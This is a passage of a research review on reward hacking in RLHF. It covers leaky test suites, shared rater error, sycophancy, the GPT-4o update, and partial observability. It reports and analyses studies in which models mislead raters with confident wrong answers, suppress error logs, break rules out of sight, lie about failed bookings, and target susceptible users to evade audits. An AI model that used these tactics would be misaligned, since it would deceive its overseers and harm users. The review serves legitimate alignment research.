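A planted loophole tests what a model does when there is a flaw it can exploit. The experimenter decides how easy the flaw is to find, so the hack rate partly reflects that decision, as it did in Wordle. The rate also doesn't indicate how many flaws an ordinary test suite contains.

Some planted loopholes resemble real accidents. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes environments in which an agent must fix a bug in an old version of a program. If the people who prepare the environment leave later versions in its history, the agent can look up the fix, much as it could open a planted solution file.

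Rajan looked for unplanned flaws in 49 SWE-bench tasks by having a language model write repairs that pass the tests but behave differently from the reference repair. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22% of tasks and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 58%. Some of these differences may be harmless. Only 8% and 22% of tasks, respectively, had repairs that differed on an input the bug report describes. Rajan also examined 873 solutions that had passed their tests, taken from the data behind an open coding agent. A language model judged 6.9% of them to be wrong, but no person checked these verdicts.

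Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied how such flaws affect training by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks. One group of runs earned reward from the original tests, about three per task, and the other from a stricter set of about a hundred per task. Zhang also used the stricter tests to score both groups on new tasks. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but the two groups' final scores on new tasks differed by only 0.2 points.

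About half of the 2,821 rewarded solutions that failed the stricter tests were demonstrably wrong. These wrong solutions did not become more frequent during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs. Zhang concludes that training selected errors the model was already making and did not teach it to exploit the tests.

This is very different from Countdown-Code, where some models came to hack almost every time, probably because one trick works on every puzzle and each success makes the model more likely to use it on the next. An unplanned gap in a test suite usually lets one particular wrong program pass on one task, and learning to write that program doesn't help the model on other tasks. Experiments with planted loopholes may therefore overstate how fast hacking would spread where the flaws are scattered and unrelated.

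Zhang's result covers small models, short programs and 400 training steps. A more capable model might find a general method for exploiting thin test suites, such as recognising the tests and tailoring its answers to them. Rajan's comparison of attackers gives some reason to expect this, since the stronger model got deviant repairs past the same 49 test suites on more than twice as many tasks as the weaker one.

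## Errors that human raters make consistently

A person who checks a program by trying a few easy inputs misses mostly the same bugs that a test suite with few cases would miss. Developers usually deal with unreliable raters by collecting more ratings, but this works only if the raters make different mistakes. If they make the same mistake, the error is in U − H, the gap between how good an output is and how good it looks to the rater, and additional ratings repeat it.

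### Random disagreement and shared error

Some rater error is close to random. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared the same pairs of answers in two sessions and preferred the same answer both times in only 68% of 75 comparisons. If each participant had a settled preference and expressed it with a fixed probability, that probability would be 80%, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes another source of noise: raters have to answer even when they are unsure, so some labels express no preference.

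Suppose raters compare a hesitant correct answer with a confident wrong one. The table shows how often a majority vote picks the wrong answer, depending on what share of the whole rater pool prefers it.

| Raters voting | 30% of the pool prefer the wrong answer | 70% of the pool prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% |
| 5 | 16% | 84% |
| 25 | 2% | 98% |

A reward model has the same problem. If raters prefer the wrong answer 70% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model scores it ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 points higher than the right one. With 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 0.42 to 1.27. With 10,000, it runs from 0.80 to 0.89, so the extra labels make the estimate more precise but still rank the wrong answer higher.

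Optimisation then amplifies the error. If a policy initially gives the confident wrong answer 10% of the time and the correct one 90%, the best policy for this reward with a KL penalty of weight 0.2 gives the wrong answer 88% of the time.

Many errors are partly shared. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that a rater's changing state during the work distorts the labels, and that the distortion survives reward modelling. If each rater's error has a variance of 1 and any two raters' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n ratings has an error variance of

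ρ + (1 − ρ)/n.

With ρ at 0.2, ten raters reduce the variance from 1 to 0.28, but no number of raters can bring it below 0.2.

The task itself can lead raters to make the same error. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked suggestions from an AI system, and those who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong accepted more incorrect suggestions than those who did not. Hiring more people under the same rule would not have solved this.

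### How a gold model hides the mistake

If 70% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a correct one, a gold reward model trained on their labels learns to score the wrong answer higher. Experimenters then treat that score as the true reward and use it to decide every label, so the raters' mistake appears in 100% of the labels. A proxy that scored the correct answer higher would count as faulty, and a policy that learned to give the correct answer would appear to get worse.

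Gao and colleagues, whose design leaves this error out, give the example of raters who choose an option that only appears to match what they want. A robotic hand, for instance, learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Detecting such an error requires a standard that doesn't come from the same raters.

### Confidence, agreement and length

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to make language models answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers annotated 300 examples for each type of error as a reference. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the answer was assertive. They also marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. The researchers concede that their reference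 is imperfect, but a reversal like this is hard to explain as random disagreement.

A second group of crowdworkers rated the answers for overall quality, and their ratings correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. This alone does not show a bias, because better answers may sound more assured. In an earlier part of the study, factual errors, which raters have to look up facts to catch, lowered the quality rating much less than refusals to answer, which raters can see at once.

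Sycophancy means seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, such as by endorsing a mistaken belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its origin in 15,000 human comparisons from a public dataset. They had GPT-4 label each pair of responses on 23 features and fitted a statistical model to predict which response people preferred. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, but people also tended to prefer truthful responses. No feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

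A small bias can still matter under optimisation. A response that wins 56% of comparisons has an advantage of 0.24 points. With the same starting policy and KL penalty as before, the share of such responses would rise from 10% to 27% if they differed from other responses in no other way, though they usually do. When Sharma and colleagues optimised responses against the reward model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

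A later paper, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), narrows the claim that human preferences teach flattery. It re-examined three preference datasets with a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Preferring an answer that agrees with a correct user is not a rater error, so counting all agreeable answers overstates the problem. The paper also cites findings that users can prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their relationships with other people, where no answer key exists.

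The evidence on length is similarly mixed. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the preferred response was on average only about three words longer than the rejected one. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where people compare chatbots, warns that longer, more confident or emoji-filled answers may win even when the information is no better, but notes that this is hard to separate from genuine preference. A rater may like emojis, for example, in which case the label is correct.

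Raters also get blamed for errors that the reward model made. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models with the majority verdicts of human evaluators on length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. In one example, people preferred an answer with specific technical details, while the reward models preferred a vague list of broad topics. That error belongs to G − P. A developer whose policy grows vaguer should therefore check what the raters chose before replacing them.

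More comparisons of the same kind may not show which feature raters are responding to. Lamparth and colleagues point out that many reward functions explain the same preference data, whatever the sample size. If confident answers in the data are nearly always correct, a rater who rewards confidence and a rater who rewards correctness give almost the same labels.

### Training against raters' weaknesses

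These studies mostly examine stored responses. Wen and colleagues instead trained policies with rewards based on human judgement, using two tasks with answer keys. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, had established the correct answers. In the second, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the tests for that problem, 34 on average.

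For the questions, the researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with two reward models. The task-specific one imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other learned from general chatbot comparisons. For programming, the researchers first watched people check code and found that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests. They therefore set the training reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, nearly as high as the correlation of 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

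People then judged 250 outputs from each model without knowing whether each output came from before or after training. The 35 raters for the questions could read the passage and had three minutes per question. The 10 programming students had ten minutes and could run the code. Raters earned more money for correct verdicts.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
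|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training with the task-specific reward, raters approved more than half of the wrong answers. The last row matters most for anyone who hopes to fix the problem with extra raters. If every wrong answer is equally likely to fool any given rater, a majority of 25 raters would have approved about 18% of the wrong answers before training and 94% after. Extra votes make the verdict worse when each rater's error rate is above one half. In programming, the error rate stayed just below one half, so more votes would still have helped a little.

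Between 71 and 90% of raters, depending on the experiment, made more errors after the model's training, so a few gullible people did not cause the change. The programming raters also spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The trained models had become better at passing the checks that people use. They supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Their wrong programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on tests, and some of these programs passed every test the rater wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full test set, while the untrained model's program failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

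As a control, the researchers trained models on the answer key. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and raters' acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less. Training in general therefore does not make outputs this misleading.

They also tried a detector that had almost perfectly identified a flaw planted in another model, but it did little better than guessing on the models they trained.

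### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs may explain a large part of these results. In the question-answering experiments, the software cut the passages so short that the policy usually could not have worked out the answer. The reward model did not receive the passage at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

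They repeated the training with the general reward model, but supplied the full passages and changed the language model and the prompts. Reward and accuracy then rose together, and accuracy passed 70%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human ratings. The original researchers replied that they had withheld the passage deliberately, to imitate judges who have no time to check a long text.

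That defence is only partly convincing, because the human raters in the study did have the passage. Their ratings still show that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. But training a policy without the necessary information, against a reward model that also lacks it, is close to planting a flaw, so the question-answering results are weak evidence of how often ordinary training would have this effect. The programming result is stronger evidence, although the software also cut off about a third of those prompts. The critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

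### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In the terms used for handwritten rewards, this is partly a misweighting. The ratings were useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they could also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term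 feedback.

OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, but none looked specifically for sycophancy. A small trial suggested that users liked the model, and OpenAI released it because of these positive signals, although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it was likely to share the errors of the new reward signal. As with a gold model trained on human labels, good results on both the trial and the reward signal could not show whether the answers were good for users.

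This is evidence that shared rater error can affect a widely used product, but it doesn't show how large the effect was. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and published no true reward to compare the ratings with.

### From a fixed error to an exploited one

Random disagreement between raters is a regressional error, while an error they share is causal when it comes from relying on a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't produce it. For example, people who know a subject tend to be both correct and confident, so confidence is a reasonable clue to correctness until a policy learns to sound confident about everything.

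A rater error is extremal when the raters' method works on ordinary outputs and fails on unusual ones. Two or three simple tests expose most of the bugs in a clumsy program, but passing them is little evidence that a program is correct if training selected it for passing simple tests. In Wen and colleagues' study, training changed the outputs the raters had to judge, which was enough to raise their error rate without any new weakness in the raters.

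Once a policy has learned to produce outputs that trigger the raters' error, the failure is also adversarial in the broad sense. Neither the programming experiment nor the GPT-4o update shows a failure that is adversarial in the strict sense.

### What a full test would need

An experiment that captures this error needs raters who work under realistic limits and an independent answer key. The policy should train on a reward learned from the verdicts those raters gave with the information they had. The experimenter can then compare the raters' errors before and after training, and train a control policy on the answer key. Wen and colleagues had most of these elements, but their programming reward simulated raters and their question-answering rewards came from other people's judgements. They also did not vary the raters' skill, so the study can't show how well more skilled raters would have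 resisted being misled.

Such studies are rare partly because they take so much labour. Theirs took 150 hours of human work to compare models before and after training. Plotting a curve with 20 points, at 250 programs per point and ten minutes per program, would take 833 hours. Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on 90,000 labels, which would take people 15,000 hours to produce at ten minutes each.

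The need for an answer key also limits which tasks researchers can use. They can check whether a program works or whether a model has endorsed a false statement about history, but they have no answer key for how much encouragement to give someone who is thinking of quitting a job. What went wrong with GPT-4o is closer to that last case.

Researchers can widen the range by preparing outputs whose order of quality they already know, as *JudgmentBench* (2026) does. To separate length from quality, *JudgmentBench* also regenerated the worse output in 300 comparisons to reverse which of the two was longer. Knowing the order can reveal a bias on tasks with no single right answer, but only for differences in quality that the researchers knew how to create. The outputs also don't come from a policy trained against those raters, so they may not trigger the rater errors that such a policy would learn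 to exploit.

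## Outcomes the rater cannot see

The programming students in Wen and colleagues' study could read every line of the code they judged, so a more skilled rater might have caught more of the bugs. Skill doesn't help when the important fact is missing from the material. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was trained to grasp objects using the judgements of people who watched video clips of it. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping. The developers solved this by adding thick white lines to the picture to help raters judge depth.

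Partial observability on the evaluator's side means that the rater scores an observation, such as a video or a log, that is consistent with more than one outcome. The policy may see everything. Pan and colleagues studied the reverse case by varying the quality of the policy's own observations, which they used as a measure of its capability. The problem can occur without sensor tampering, as it did with the robot, whose camera worked properly.

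### A rater who fills in the gaps

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical model of such a rater. The policy produces a run s, with a true return G(s), which is its total true reward. The rater sees only the observation O(s) and assigns a probability B to each run s′ that might explain it. The run's apparent return is the average over those explanations:

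apparent return of s = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′).

The rater chooses between runs based on their apparent returns, with Bradley–Terry randomness. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback ignores the difference between a run and what the rater observes of it. If comparisons are unlimited and each state always produces the same observation, it learns the apparent return and selects the policy whose runs look best on average. Lang and colleagues consider this model of the rater optimistic, since real people don't calculate expected values.

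Suppose two policies install software and each succeeds 60% of the time. A success is worth 1 and a failure 0. The open policy's log shows both successes and errors. The hiding policy silences all output, which lowers its true reward by 0.05 per run, and the rater can't see that penalty either. When the log shows neither a success nor an error, the rater assumes a 90% chance that the installation worked.

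| Policy | Rater's average score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Hiding | 0.90 | 0.55 |

Training on this rater's comparisons selects the hiding policy. If that policy hid only the errors, its score would rise further, to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, because the rater would give each confirmed success a 1.

Adding more raters would not help, since they would all read the same blank log. It would help if the rater knew how often the hiding policy succeeds and the penalty for hiding, because they would then score each blank log at 0.55. Lang and colleagues show that apparent and true values always match for a perfectly rational rater who knows both the policy and the environment, though they call this case unrealistic.

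### Hiding failures and paying to show successes

Lang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rater error. A policy's overestimation error is the average amount by which its runs look better than they are, counting any run that looks worse as zero. Its underestimation error is the same average for runs that look worse than they are, with the others counted as zero. The hiding policy fails in 40% of runs, which look 0.95 too good, and succeeds in the other 60%, which look 0.05 too bad, so its overestimation error is 0.38 and its underestimation error is 0.03.

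They then define two failures by comparison with the policy that is truly best:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a larger overestimation error and a higher apparent value.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a smaller underestimation error but a lower true value, because it pays too much to make its work look good.

Their theorem covers cases where the policy with the highest apparent value is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not have the highest apparent value. The selected policy must then show at least one of the two failures. The proof rests on an identity:

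apparent value − true value = overestimation error − underestimation error.

The selected policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best policy, so the gap between its apparent and true value is larger. That gap equals the policy's overestimation error minus its underestimation error. The selected policy must therefore have a larger overestimation error, which is deceptive inflation, or a smaller underestimation error, which is overjustification.

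A suspicious rater can still score a hidden failure above an honest error message. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, a failed installation loses 5 points, and the user dislikes hidden failures even more. If a hidden failure loses 6 (an illustrative value), a rater who is 80% sure that a blank log conceals one scores the log at −4.8. An honest error message scores −5, so hiding the failure scores higher unless the rater is more than about 83% sure.

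In another example, the installer for a software package normally writes to the log only when it fails. The policy can skip the installation, install quietly, or install with a detailed log that the user would rather not read. A success is worth 5 points, a failure −1 and skipping 0. Suppose installation works half the time and the detailed log takes 1 point off a success. The last two columns show the rater's scores, depending on how likely the rater thinks a blank log is to mean a quiet success.

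| Policy | True value | Score at 90% trust | Score at 10% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install quietly | 2.0 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install with detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A trusting rater rewards the policy for doing nothing, and a suspicious one rewards needless detail. The quiet installation never earns the highest reward at any level of trust, because skipping it leaves the same blank log without the risk of a visible failure.

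With the suspicious rater, the selected policy's score and its true value are both 1.5, but the policy could earn half a point more. An experimenter who looked only for a gap between proxy and true reward would miss this overjustification, because it shows up only when the policy is compared with a better one.

### Working back to the true reward

A developer who knew what the rater believed could correct for it. If raters praise the robot because they think it has grasped the ball, the developer could assign the reward to grasping instead of to hovering in front of the camera.

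This correction has limits even when the developer's model of the rater is exactly right. In the first installation example, a success leaves the same log whether or not the policy was also set to silence errors. Suppose the rater thinks the two cases equally likely and scores the log at 11 points. That score fits a true return of 11 in both cases, but it also fits 1 without silencing and 21 with it. A policy trained on the second pair might learn to silence errors, and no further comparisons would reveal the mistake. Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for the set of changes to the return that leave all feedback the same. They prove that comparisons determine the true return, up to an added constant, exactly when the ambiguity contains only zero.

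This condition holds in the second example. Two runs still produce the same log there, but a run's return is the sum of the rewards for its states, so the rater's judgements of other runs determine how the average return divides between the two. Ordinary noise can also be harmless, because enough comparisons determine the return if the noise doesn't permanently erase any distinction and the rater reasons correctly about it.

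Lang and colleagues tried the correction with a simulated rater in four settings, two for each example. The standard method missed the best policy in all four, and the corrected method found it in three. They attribute one of the three successes to luck because some ambiguity remained, so the theory explains two, both in the second example. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. But the four settings are toy problems in which the researchers specified the rater's beliefs themselves.

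Because nobody holds probabilities over every possible history of a computer, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes beliefs as lists of features, such as how strongly the rater believes the ball was grasped. The true return is a weighted sum of the features actually present, and the rater's score applies the same weights to the features the rater believes are present. The developer can recover the true return if every real combination of features is a weighted sum of combinations that the rater sometimes believes in. For example, if raters never believe that the robot has damaged anything, their scores contain no information about how much they mind damage.

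Developers don't know a rater's features either. Lang and Forré show that they can use a broader model instead, if it can represent every return and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows and also meets the recovery condition. They suggest building it from the internal representations of a large AI model, but their work is theoretical and they did not test this.

### Assistants that hide information to help

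Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* whether an assistant that shares the user's goals would ever hide anything. They define observation interference as taking an action that leaves the user with strictly less information than another available action with the same effects and the same immediate reward. The hiding policy's silence would not count as interference, because it lowers the reward by 0.05.

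An assistant whose reward depends on what the user does next can do best by revealing errors. In a simple case, an installation works half the time, and the user can then run an experiment that gains 1 point if the installation worked and loses 2 if it did not. Without a log, running the experiment loses half a point on average, so the user does nothing. With a log, the user runs it only when the installation worked, so the average gain is half a point. The best assistant therefore turns logging on. Training on ratings can instead favour hiding errors, because the reward is then the rater's opinion of the run.

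Emmons and colleagues also find three reasons for a well-meaning assistant to interfere. One is to convey something it can't tell the user, such as which versions of a program will work on the user's computer, by removing the others from the list. Another is to learn the user's preferences, for example by presenting two similar machines as different kinds to see which one the user picks. The first reason disappears if the assistant can send messages freely, and the second if the user can too, but they point out that real messages take time and can be misunderstood.

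The third reason is that users make mistakes. One of two command options is better than the other by either 1 point or 7, with equal probability. A full manual gives the difference, while a short summary says only which option is better, so a user who reads the summary expects a difference of 4. If the user chooses with Bradley–Terry randomness, the summary yields 3.93 points on average and the manual 3.86. The manual yields less because a user who learns that the difference is 1 point chooses the worse option 27% of the time.

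Withholding information is therefore not enough to show reward hacking. An experimenter who flagged every suppressed item would count the helpful version list as a hack. The experimenter needs the true reward to tell that list apart from a hidden error.

### Testbeds that restrict the evaluator's view

Some experiments hide part of the outcome from a simulated evaluator. Lang and Forré describe one by Cloud and colleagues (2024), in which the overseer could not tell whether the policy had reached a diamond (good) or a ghost (bad). The policy learned to approach the ghost. They also cite Denison and colleagues' work on reward tampering, where a language model changed a file without the evaluator's knowledge, which made an unfinished checklist look complete.

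Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, rewarded language models for the final outcome but kept the full record for scoring. In one task, three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters answered questions using a search tool, and could also use a forbidden tool that gave access to the correct answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised their use of the forbidden tool from less than 1% of the time to more than 99%. They passed the result off as an ordinary search only 5 to 15% of the time, so they were mostly breaking a rule out of sight without lying about it.

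In a second task, a user questioned the model, which played a professional with a mistake or a bad motive to hide. The paper says that training raised deception to nearly 100% on every task, but its results show that the rate on this task fell for two of the three models, in one case from 69% to 31%. A rater's blind spot encourages concealment only if concealment raises the score, and the reward model used here may not always have given concealing replies higher scores.

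The researchers' remedy adds a monitor that reads the full record and learns alongside the model. It reduced use of the forbidden tool to zero in the question-answering task, but it also added a penalty to the reward, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of seeing more of the record. OpenAI's white lines come closer to isolating the effect of a clearer view, since they changed what the raters could see and left the task alone, but OpenAI's post reports no measurements.

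### Why most testbeds leave this error out

Pan and colleagues' formulas take their inputs directly from the simulator, and a gold reward model receives the same complete response as the proxy trained on its labels. Neither design has an evaluator who sees less than the experimenter.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compared human raters with a simulated rater. The people watched clips of one or two seconds, while the simulated rater's preferences came from the true reward. In the Atari game Qbert, training on simulated preferences eventually came close to training on the real score. With human preferences, the policy never got past the first level, perhaps because such short clips are confusing. An experiment with only the simulated rater would have missed this problem.

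A few environments, such as the absent-supervisor gridworld and Countdown-Code, partly reproduce this problem because their evaluators don't observe everything the policy does. But these evaluators apply a fixed rule that includes no guess about what happened out of view. As the quiet-installation example shows, whether the policy does nothing or does too much can depend on that guess. To model the guess, an experimenter has to choose what the rater believes, and that choice largely determines the result unless the beliefs come from real people.

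### From blind spot to exploit

A fixed blind spot is a scope error, as when a city monitors traffic only on its highways. It becomes a causal failure when the policy changes what the rater can see. For example, a log without errors is normally good evidence that an installation works, because failures produce error messages. If the policy suppresses those messages, a clean log is no longer good evidence. Protecting the log from later edits would not help, because the messages never reach it.

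Deceptive inflation is also adversarial in the broad sense. Lang and colleagues define it by the rater's errors and the policy's apparent value, not by the policy's intent, so the word "deceptive" does not imply the strict sense. Overjustification need not be adversarial in either sense. The suspicious rater scores the detailed installation correctly but undervalues the quiet one, so training selects against it.

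## Raters and reward models that change as the policy changes

The trusting and suspicious raters in the installation example keep the same beliefs throughout training. A real user who found that several blank logs had hidden failed installations would start to distrust blank logs, which would change how they rate the policy. Most testbeds exclude this change because the experimenter fixes the evaluator before training starts.

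Developers often change their evaluators. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes the usual cycle. After optimising the policy against a reward model, developers collect comparisons of the new policy's responses, add them to the reward model's training data and start again. The paper says this approach has been validated in real systems such as Claude and the Llama series. Newer methods, such as the one in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), update the reward model during policy training. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a general shift towards training the policy and reward model together. Developers also fix checkers after finding exploits, as researchers did with Terminal-Bench.

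Retraining changes P, the proxy. If nothing else changes, the experimenter can keep using the same true reward. Experience with a model can also change H, the rater's judgement, so that the same answer looks better or worse than it did a month earlier. The experimenter then needs a standard that does not depend on the rater. People can also come to want something different, which changes U, the intended outcome, and somebody then has to decide which version of their wishes counts.

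### What retraining should achieve

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning law to predict the effect of retraining. Suppose a policy moves a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Each round adds (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)) to the gold score, so the total is

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

Retraining therefore adds βd ln k. With the invented coefficients used earlier (α = 0.6 and β = 0.2), a policy trained against a single reward model has lost all its gain at a distance of about 20. A policy that covers the same distance in four rounds has a gold score of about 0.2 × 20 × ln 4 ≈ 5.5. The term αd is the same for any number of rounds, so the formula predicts that retraining recovers none of the regressional loss.

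The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, although a reward model trained on more labels should have a lower β. It also assumes that distances add up, which requires each round to push the policy in roughly the same direction. If the policy moved a distance of 5 in each of four rounds, with each move at right angles to the others, it would end up 10 from its starting point instead of 20.

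Gao and colleagues also warn that the formula can hold only up to some number of rounds. At a fixed distance, ln k grows without limit as the number of rounds increases, so the formula predicts an arbitrarily high score for enough tiny rounds. This problem comes from the original law, whose slope is infinite at the starting point.

### Four rounds against a gold model

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested retraining the proxy, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy and proxies of 70 or 160 million parameters. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, the gold model picked the better answer in each pair, and they trained a new proxy on those choices. They ran nearly every variant with eight random seeds.

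In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model each round kept a positive gold score at high divergence. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and slight overoptimisation remained.

Proxies trained on pooled labels from all rounds did best, so some of the improvement came from having more labels. But proxies trained only on the latest round's labels also avoided the collapse, even though that round had no more labels than the first. Having labels that covered the policy's current outputs therefore helped too, as one would expect if much of the error was extremal.

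These results do not confirm Gao and colleagues' formula, because restarting the policy keeps distance from accumulating. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, as the formula assumes, they got their worst results. The policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not exceed zero in the third or fourth. They attribute this to prolonged training making the policy's outputs less varied. Each round ran for 6,000 steps, well past the peak in the first round, so stopping earlier might have tested the formula more fairly.

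*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) studies algorithms that alternate between updating the reward model and the policy. It reports that earlier algorithms of this kind "tank" after some number of batches. Its own algorithm needed an adjustment, an "affirmative nudge", to perform strongly.

### Correct labels that reinforce an error

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining can reinforce the errors a policy exploits. They find this particularly likely when the reward model is too simple to represent the true reward.

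This can happen even with perfectly accurate labels. Suppose an answer with y paragraphs has a quality of y(10 − y), which peaks at 25 with five paragraphs. Suppose also that the reward model can only score an answer by giving a fixed number of points per paragraph.

| Paragraphs the policy now writes | True quality | Points per paragraph after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 5 |
| 8 | 16 | 2 |
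| 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

After every retraining, the reward model scores the policy's current answers exactly right but gives a higher score for one more paragraph, so the policy keeps adding paragraphs until the quality is zero. Having raters compare answers does not necessarily solve this. If they compare each answer with a fixed one-paragraph answer, whose quality is 9, longer answers keep winning until they reach nine paragraphs.

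At ten paragraphs, retraining leaves the reward model unchanged. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model performatively stable if optimising a policy against it and retraining on the results returns the same reward model. The example shows that a stable reward model can still lead to terrible answers. Retraining may also never converge. The standard guarantee of convergence requires that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's outputs, and Wolf and colleagues note that reinforcement learning generally doesn't meet this condition.

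Gauthier and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a simulation where the reward model, a small neural network, learned from the exact true reward of recent outputs. The policy first approached the best output and then drifted away from it. Giving the reward model more capacity could substantially improve the result. Their remedy adjusts each output's score according to how much the reward model overrates it and how strongly retraining would change that score.

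The researchers also tested the correction on a language model with 1 billion parameters. On 817 questions, a separate judge preferred the corrected policy in 63% of the comparisons that were not ties. That version used the simulated rater's true preferences, which a developer would not have for every candidate answer. A version that estimated the error from successive reward models won only 55%. The researchers retrained only the reward model's final layer, which limited how much it could learn from new labels. The correction helped in that setting, but the test did not measure how often ordinary retraining fails.

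### Simulated users who reward harmful answers

Changing the reward model does not change the rater. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a policy can exploit or influence its raters. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

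| Environment | What the policy learned | Why the simulated users rewarded it |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Encouraging violence, theft or drug use | They wanted support for the urge |
| Booking assistance | Claiming that a failed booking had worked | They could not see the error |
| Action advice | Talking undecided users into harmful acts | They enjoyed the act and rated later replies higher |
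| Political questions | Agreeing with extreme views | They already held those views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the model had already been through safety training. But only the action-advice environment contains a rater whose judgement the policy changes. In the others, the policy exploits a wish, a blind spot or an opinion that the user already has. Williams and colleagues call the action-advice setup unrealistic because every user has a good experience after the harmful act.

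In a more realistic version of the therapy environment, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these were 2% of users, the policy learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while behaving properly with everyone else. Such targeting is hard to detect by sampling. An auditor who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. The policy also scored about the same as the untrained model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

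To target a rater, a policy needs information about that person. Paid raters are harder to target because a policy usually learns nothing about them individually and can only exploit weaknesses shared by the whole group.

The researchers also tried to fix the feedback. Mixing in safety data helped little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some environments. In booking assistance, it stopped the policy from lying about bookings, but the policy then learned to talk users out of making them, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Correcting one error led the policy to exploit another, as it did when a length penalty made answers more confident.

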